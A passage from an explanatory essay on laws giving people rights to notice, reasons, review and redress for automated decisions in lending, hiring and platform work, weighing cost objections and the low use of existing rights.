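| Colorado, from 2027 | Yes | Yes | Where commercially reasonable | Only wrong data | No | No |
| Canada's directive | Yes | Yes | Human decides if impact is high | Through existing appeals | No | No |

Most of these laws require notice and reasons, but far fewer provide for reversing the decision or compensating the person. That is understandable where a private company can choose its customers. A court can order a bank to correct its record of Nadia's debts, but ordering it to lend to her is a much bigger step. The gap is harder to justify for public agencies, because a person who meets the conditions for a benefit has a right to it.

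None of the laws in the table requires an organisation that finds one error to search its past decisions for others and tell the people affected. The Platform Work Directive requires the platform to fix the system, which protects workers only from then on. UK financial law comes closer, because the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks and advisers, can order firms to find customers they have harmed and compensate them. It used this power in 2022 for steelworkers who had received bad pension advice. The power applies whether or not software was involved, so it could extend to a faulty lending model, but no equivalent power covers employers or landlords.

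The laws also do little for people who never learn that anything went wrong. US credit law handles this best because it requires lenders to send a letter explaining every refusal, so applicants learn the reason even if they don't know that software was involved.

### Would more rights help?

The usual objection is cost. Suppose an employer rejects 10,000 applicants a year and 3% of them ask for a review that takes 20 minutes. The reviews would take 100 hours and cost €4,000 at €40 an hour. If applicants used AI to draft requests and all 10,000 asked, the reviews would take about 3,300 hours and cost about €133,000. A small employer might stop using the software, or stop advertising jobs openly and hire people it already knows. The cost is manageable at ordinary rates of complaint, and the employer can reduce it by letting applicants check the work history the software extracted before they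 are scored, which would have let Clara correct hers in a minute.

Rights can also make decisions more defensive. A lender has a reason to approve doubtful loans if it faces claims from people it refuses but none from people it should have refused. This is a reason to limit compensation to identifiable errors and leave the lender's cut-off alone. Companies may also add a recruiter or loan officer mainly to keep decisions outside Article 22. This problem comes from how Article 22 defines its scope, and lawmakers can avoid it by covering decisions that merely involve automation, as the Consumer Credit Directive does.

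The best-supported objection to a new right to contest decisions is that people rarely use the rights they already have. Few US patients appeal when an insurer refuses to pay, and there is no reason to expect job applicants to appeal more often. Lawmakers might create the right and feel that they have dealt with the problem, while most errors go uncorrected.

But a right can help people who never use it. The Austrian woman turned down for a €10 phone contract obtained a ruling on explanations that applies in every EU country, and the French drivers' complaint led to a decision about a practice that affected many others. Both cases took years, and neither would have been possible without a right to enforce. Low use of these rights is a better reason to make companies act without being asked than to abandon the rights. If a lender must send reasons with every refusal, or a platform must state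 its grounds on the day it suspends someone, people get useful information whether or not they know the law.
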